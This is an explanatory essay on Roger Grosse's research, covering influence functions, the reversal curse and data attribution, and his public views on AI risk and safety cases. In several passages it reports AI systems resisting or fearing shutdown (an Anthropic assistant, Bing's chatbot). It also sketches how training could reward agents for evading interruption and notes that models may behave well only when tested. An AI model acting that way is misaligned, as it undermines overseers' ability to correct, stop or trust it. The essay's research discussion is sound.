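Grosse and colleagues suggested that the network's lower layers process the words it has read, while its upper layers work out the detailed prediction of the next word. If so, an update that links a name to an office in one order would barely affect the reverse link. They warned that real training might still produce the reverse link through changes that influence functions miss.

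At about the same time, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of order by training models, in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts about people, with 30 paraphrases of each fact, and asked about them in both directions. When the description came before the name in training, the largest model gave the right name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1% of the time. For facts that put the name first, it scored 50.0% in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse. In that reverse test, the correct name was no more probable than a random one, so the model's probabilities showed no partial learning either.

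Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This evidence is less direct, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in the training data. When the fact is in the prompt, however, models can reverse it easily.

Grosse called the fine-tuning results an experimental validation of what his group had inferred from influence functions. That seems fair, since a calculation on a finished model had pointed to a failure that showed up in real training. However, this was one qualitative result, and the test used fine-tuning, not pretraining. Berglund and colleagues also note that Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found the same failure in models trained from scratch.

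The failure depends on how developers train a model. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions while keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks.

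### From influence functions to unrolled training

The 2023 experiments covered only pretraining, not the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. The assistant that refused shutdown was also larger than any of the four models in the searches. The results therefore help to explain how a model became able to give such an answer, but not why the assistant gave that answer rather than another. Grosse and colleagues also searched only a fraction of the training data and left out the attention layers, which carry information between tokens.

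Fine-tuning is hard to handle because its effect depends on earlier training. In the abstract of another talk, *Challenges in Scalable Training Data Attribution*, Grosse identified two obstacles: Hessians are difficult to compute with, and influence functions don't capture the optimizer's *implicit bias*, its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. He proposed differentiating through the training procedure, a method called *unrolling*.

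If an example causes a small difference $\delta_k$ in the parameters at step $k$, gradient descent changes that difference at the next step:

$$\delta_{k+1} = (I - \eta H_k)\,\delta_k.$$

With one parameter, a curvature of 1 and a step size of 0.1, each training step preserves 90% of any earlier shift in the parameter. If an example shifts the parameter by 0.3, about 0.10 of that shift remains after ten more steps and almost none after a hundred. Ordinary influence functions don't account for when an example appeared in training.

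Exact unrolling requires the parameters from every training step, which is impractical for a large model. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024), Bae, Lin and colleagues, including Grosse, divided training into segments and assumed that the gradients and curvature stay statistically steady within each one. Their method, SOURCE, needed only six saved checkpoints in the experiments and can treat pretraining and fine-tuning as separate stages.

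To test SOURCE, they trained models on 100 random subsets of the data and compared the actual results with the predictions. The *linear datamodeling score* is the rank correlation between the two, so 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. SOURCE outperformed earlier methods on tasks that included image classification and language modelling, especially when training had stopped early or had several stages. A later paper, *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), returned to the other obstacle, the inverse-Hessian calculation, with an iterative method called ASTRA.

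### Tests and improvements in 2025 and 2026

Even exact derivatives through training can poorly predict how removing data will change a model. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on web text and arithmetic, computed these derivatives with a method called MAGIC, and then removed data and retrained to test the predictions. Over a full run of 30,518 steps with 86 million parameters, many scores grew too large for the computer to represent. After this was fixed, the linear datamodeling score was 0.17 to 0.22, which was statistically indistinguishable from chance. Over windows of 100 steps in a model with 152 million parameters, it was 0.86 to 0.99.

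Even the accurate rankings held for only one training run. When Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, batch size or optimizer, the rankings of the same blocks of text correlated at 0.09 at most. Patterns across whole types of data were more stable. Worked arithmetic examples, for instance, were consistently over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. The models were tiny, and Lee and colleagues left out SOURCE because it needed too much computation, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about naming one document as the cause of a behaviour.

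In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution methods could trace facts to a known source. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so it could have learned them only from the documents they had written. In one task, as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that EK-FAC recovered fell from 0.70 to 0.45. SOURCE stayed below 0.35. Keyword search did well throughout, helped by the distinctive invented names. It is therefore a sensible baseline for tracing facts, although Grosse's group had found that it missed more abstract connections.

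Part of the problem was the loss. When the model gives a token probability $p$, the gradient of the usual loss contains a factor of $1 - p$. If the model is 99% sure of the token that states the fact, that factor is 0.01, and less relevant tokens can outweigh that one. Yu and colleagues removed the factor by using a different loss, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$, and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Together, the changes raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. On a separate benchmark that involved retraining, the new loss alone improved results by up to 4.9 times.

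The computation has also become much less demanding. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four H200 graphics processors. Their software was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. But each speed test covered only 512 training sequences, and searching a full pretraining collection would take vastly more computation. Timaeus, an AI safety research group, avoids inverting the Hessian by using random sampling to estimate a covariance. It reports that this method handles large models better but large datasets worse.

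Outside researchers usually can't obtain a commercial model's parameters. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, tried using a substitute model. It gave useful scores when it had the same general architecture as the target, even if the two differed in size, but not when the architectures were mismatched. The researchers assumed full access to the training data, which developers of commercial models rarely give.

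In the abstract for *Efficient Retrieval of Influential LLM Training Examples*, a Cambridge talk in March 2026, Grosse (2026) wrote that a method both accurate and scalable had "remained an elusive goal". He proposed separating the problem of estimating an example's causal effect from that of efficiently finding the highest-scoring examples. He also presented a search method that works with many estimators, including EK-FAC, and can give high confidence that it has found the top-scoring examples. The method would address the gaps left by searching only part of the data in 2023, but it would not correct the scores themselves, where Lee and Yu found the most trouble.

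## What Grosse has said in public about AI risk

Grosse accepted the arguments for AI risk well before he began working on it. He told University of Toronto Magazine in 2024 that he had long followed the debate and had "sort of bought into the arguments" that very powerful systems would probably end badly for people, but had thought such systems were far away. He said that in 2019 he would have told people that deep learning could do many amazing things but could not reason. By 2024 he thought it made sense to say that a model reasons if it works through a problem step by step as a person would.

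### From a distant danger to an urgent one

Grosse's earliest known statement on AI risk is his profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The profile is undated, but the web address of its photograph suggests September 2021. Grosse wrote that people would probably build machines smarter than themselves "in the next few decades" and that the only hope for a good outcome was to prepare well in advance. His reason was that no earlier dangerous technology had deliberately pursued long-term goals that might conflict with ours.

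The research he planned then was already largely about checking AI systems. One project was to train networks to give answers that are easy to verify. In a *prover-verifier game*, one network is trained to convince another that its answer is right, and Grosse's group wanted to design games in which the two networks could reach a stable outcome only by finding a genuine system of proof. He also wanted to know when training is likely to produce a *mesa-optimizer*, a network that itself searches for ways to reach some objective, which may differ from the one its developers intended.

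In 2023 he signed two joint statements. One, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, is a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The list of signatories gives Grosse's affiliations as Toronto and Anthropic. Other signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Grosse's Toronto colleagues Duvenaud and Maddison. The statement contains no date, probability or mechanism, so signing it commits a person to little more than taking the risk seriously.

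The other, much more specific statement came out of a meeting near Oxford in October 2023 between researchers from China and several Western countries, and Grosse was one of its 19 signatories. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the signatories believed that AI might pose an existential risk "in the coming decades". They wanted governments to register the most capable models and require independent audits, and leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also proposed immediately shutting down any system that crossed certain red lines, along with all its copies, and requiring developers to convince regulators that their systems would not cross them.

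Grosse did not sign the statements from the next two meetings in the series, in Beijing and Venice, according to the signatory list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Participants drew up these statements at the meetings, so he may not have attended.

At the start of 2024, Grosse told his students that systems built in the next few years could plausibly have some ability to pursue goals without human oversight. This isn't directly comparable to the forecast of decades in the 2021 profile, which was about machines smarter than people, but he clearly thought the problem had become more pressing. On his current home page, Grosse writes that because AI is progressing so fast, alignment "seems like the most important thing we can be working on now". The page lists his Schwartz Reisman chair, so this version dates from July 2024 or later. He does not appear to have published a probability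 of catastrophe or a date for superhuman AI.

No statement by Grosse on AI risk dated 2025 or 2026 has turned up, though he has kept giving research talks. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The GitHub user akrolsmir posted a copy of the signatures from the day of publication (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). It lists 867 names, including Amodei and Barak but not Grosse. His absence doesn't show that he declined to sign, since another 267 people had signed anonymously and more signed later.

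### Unintended abilities, autonomy and accidental goals

Grosse starts by arguing that a system built for one purpose mostly does harm through that purpose, so its designers know roughly where to look for problems. But a general system may also be good at things nobody built it for. His examples for students were biotechnology, cyberwarfare and autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself onto other computers and keeps itself running.

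Autonomy makes this worse. Someone has to decide to misuse a chatbot's instructions for breaking into a server, whereas an agent that can carry out the same instructions could break in without anyone deciding to, if that would help with its task. Grosse told students that combining this knowledge with autonomy dramatically increases the "attack surface", a security term for all the places where something could go wrong.

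By July 2026 both abilities were familiar inside AI companies. In comments that akrolsmir copied along with the signatures, Alex Cloud of Anthropic described no longer writing code and instead giving Claude high-level instructions for running experiments. Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, wrote that the leading agents could find and exploit flaws in real software. This fits what Grosse expected in 2024. The software example is less clear-cut, though, because developers do train models to program, and skill at finding flaws is hard to separate from skill at fixing them.

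Grosse has also discussed where a harmful goal might come from. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a journalist, Jacob Roach, that it feared being shut down and wished it were human. Grosse suspected that something in the training data, such as science fiction about conscious machines, had led to this answer. His group had inferred something similar about the Anthropic assistant that resisted shutdown. He told the University of Toronto Magazine that he would be much more concerned if some part of the training procedure rewarded self-preservation and led to a survival instinct.

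He didn't describe how that could happen, but it is easy to construct an example. Suppose developers train an agent on long tasks, with a reward of 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise, and an interruption stops one attempt in ten. An agent that accepts interruptions averages 0.9, while one that gets around them averages 1. Training therefore favours the second agent, although nobody meant to reward it for avoiding shutdown. The developers could remove this incentive by not scoring interrupted attempts, but they would have to notice the incentive first.

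The magazine also interviewed Sheila McIlraith, a Toronto computer scientist, who gave an example from Stuart Russell. A robot that has to fetch coffee may adopt the further goal of getting to the front of the line quickly, and may hurt people on the way because nobody told it not to. The robot works out this extra goal from its task, whereas in Grosse's example training would reinforce the behaviour directly.

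Neither case depends on the AI being conscious. Grosse does not think the Bing chatbot was conscious or felt fear. He says only that an AI can behave "as if it had a goal, even though it wasn't programmed in". An agent that disables its off switch creates the same problem for its operators whether or not it feels anything.

### Why "Trust us" is not enough

At the Toronto panel, Grosse said that safeguarding models with potentially catastrophic abilities would take new research ideas and principles. "Developers saying, 'Trust us' is not sufficient," he said, adding that it was not a good foundation for policy. The University of Toronto's account dates the panel to September 10 but omits the year. It was most likely 2024, and can't have been earlier because the account already describes him as holding the Schwartz Reisman chair.

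He has worked on an alternative, the *safety case*. The British government's AI institute, UK AISI, takes its definition from a Ministry of Defence standard, which defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The use and environment matter for AI because a good safety case for a chatbot would not cover the same model working as an agent with access to a company's servers.

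In late 2024, on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Grosse sketched three possible arguments that a strategically capable model will not commit sabotage. He acknowledged that none of them fully succeeded.

Grosse has been a senior fellow of AI2050, a fellowship programme of the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences, since 2024. According to the summary of his project, AGI systems will learn potentially catastrophic capabilities, and developers will have to demonstrate that these systems are safe but lack the algorithms to do so. Grosse proposed to work on two of the missing pieces, which are working out which properties of a model have changed after a stage of training, and finding rare behaviours or putting a limit on their probability.

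Solving the first problem would let developers reuse evidence. Suppose a developer has a convincing case for a model and then fine-tunes it to write more politely. If the developer could show that nothing else changed, the old case would still hold. Comparing answers before and after fine-tuning can't show this, because it only reveals changes on the questions someone thought to ask. Influence functions don't solve the problem either, because they start from a behaviour someone has already noticed.

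Simple arithmetic shows why rare behaviours are so difficult. If a model misbehaves with probability $p$ on each use, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in $n$ independent tests is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

Setting this to 0.05 gives $p \approx 3/n$, the usual 95% upper limit after $n$ clean tests. After 10,000 clean tests, the limit is about 0.0003, which still allows about 300 failures a day for a model used a million times a day. A limit of one in a billion would take about 3 billion clean tests. The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use. If a model can recognize a test and behave well only then, no number of clean results gives a limit.

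One can calculate the probability of a particular answer from a language model's token probabilities, without waiting for the answer to appear. An answer of ten tokens with a probability of 0.1 each has a probability of one in ten billion. But a malign plan could take too many forms, and follow too many prompts, for anyone to add up all the probabilities. A useful method would need to estimate the total from a manageable number of calculations.

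Developers have since tried to write real safety cases. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, described Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model. The 60-page report took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and covered nine representative routes to catastrophic harm. Safety cases usually argue from a model's limited capability, its alignment or the controls around it, but Bowman found this approach inadequate for current models. Writing the report also revealed practical constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed, which is a reason not to expect too much of sketches like Grosse's. Anthropic was assessing its own model, so the report improves on "Trust us" only to the extent that outsiders can check its evidence.

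*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) draws on safety assurance, the established discipline of arguing that engineered systems are safe, to criticize this line of work. It finds significant limitations in how alignment researchers have borrowed the discipline's ideas. It builds an alternative case about dangerous weapons knowledge and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Grosse had said that new principles would be needed, which may be true of rare behaviours and deception, but this criticism suggests that alignment researchers have not yet made full use of existing ones.

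### Objections and his replies

One objection is that all this is speculation. Thorstad's doubts about theorems on power-seeking are a careful version of this objection, which Grosse answers by defending thought experiments. Grosse's own record only partly supports that answer. He says he underestimated deep learning in 2019, which shows that waiting for clear evidence can leave little time to prepare. But it also shows that he can misjudge where the technology is going, and next time he could overestimate it.

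Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere for AI, objected to how little the 2023 extinction statement covered. In The Logic's *Cohere for AI head urges ‘a more serious discussion’ on AI risk*, Hooker said one reason for not signing was that the whole text could be recited during a panel. That is a fair criticism of the statement, which the Center for AI Safety had kept short to make severe risks easier to discuss. It applies much less to the October statement, which included audits and red lines. The signatures also don't show that experts agreed. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed and Yann LeCun did not.

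Others worry that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, responded that the statement did not stop anyone from dealing with algorithmic bias or misinformation, WRAL TechWire reported. Grosse gave a fuller reply in his course description, where he called privacy, unfair decisions, misinformation, unemployment, the concentration of power and military arms races pressing issues that deserve serious research and activism. He separated them from alignment because they follow directly from what people designed the systems to do.

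This explains why a course on alignment would leave those subjects to others. But the objection is about how to divide money and talent between alignment and those subjects, which this doesn't settle. The October 2023 statement did address money, calling for a third of research budgets to go to safety, although some safety work, such as preventing misuse, would help with present harms too.

The remaining objection concerns his job. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who appeared with Grosse on a 2024 podcast, said that private companies were developing AI almost entirely alone, so the public and academics could not fully see how it worked. Hadfield had advised OpenAI until 2023 and was not criticizing Grosse, but her point applies to anyone who judges AI risk from inside a company. Such a person may also add to the danger. Swante Scholz, a Google engineer who signed the 2026 letter, worried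 that Google was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely.

Grosse has not answered either point directly. The closest he has come is saying on the same podcast, in a remark the University of Toronto quotes, that working on AI systems while investigating their safety is a "difficult needle to thread". He added that more capable models bring new requirements, including keeping them secure from bad actors and making sure they won't intentionally carry out harmful plans. His concern about AI can't have come from his job, since he wrote the Future of Life Institute profile about two years before he joined Anthropic. It is harder to tell whether the job affects his view of Anthropic's own models. But the October 2023 statement that he and Hadfield signed proposes compulsory registration and independent audits, which would apply to Anthropic too.
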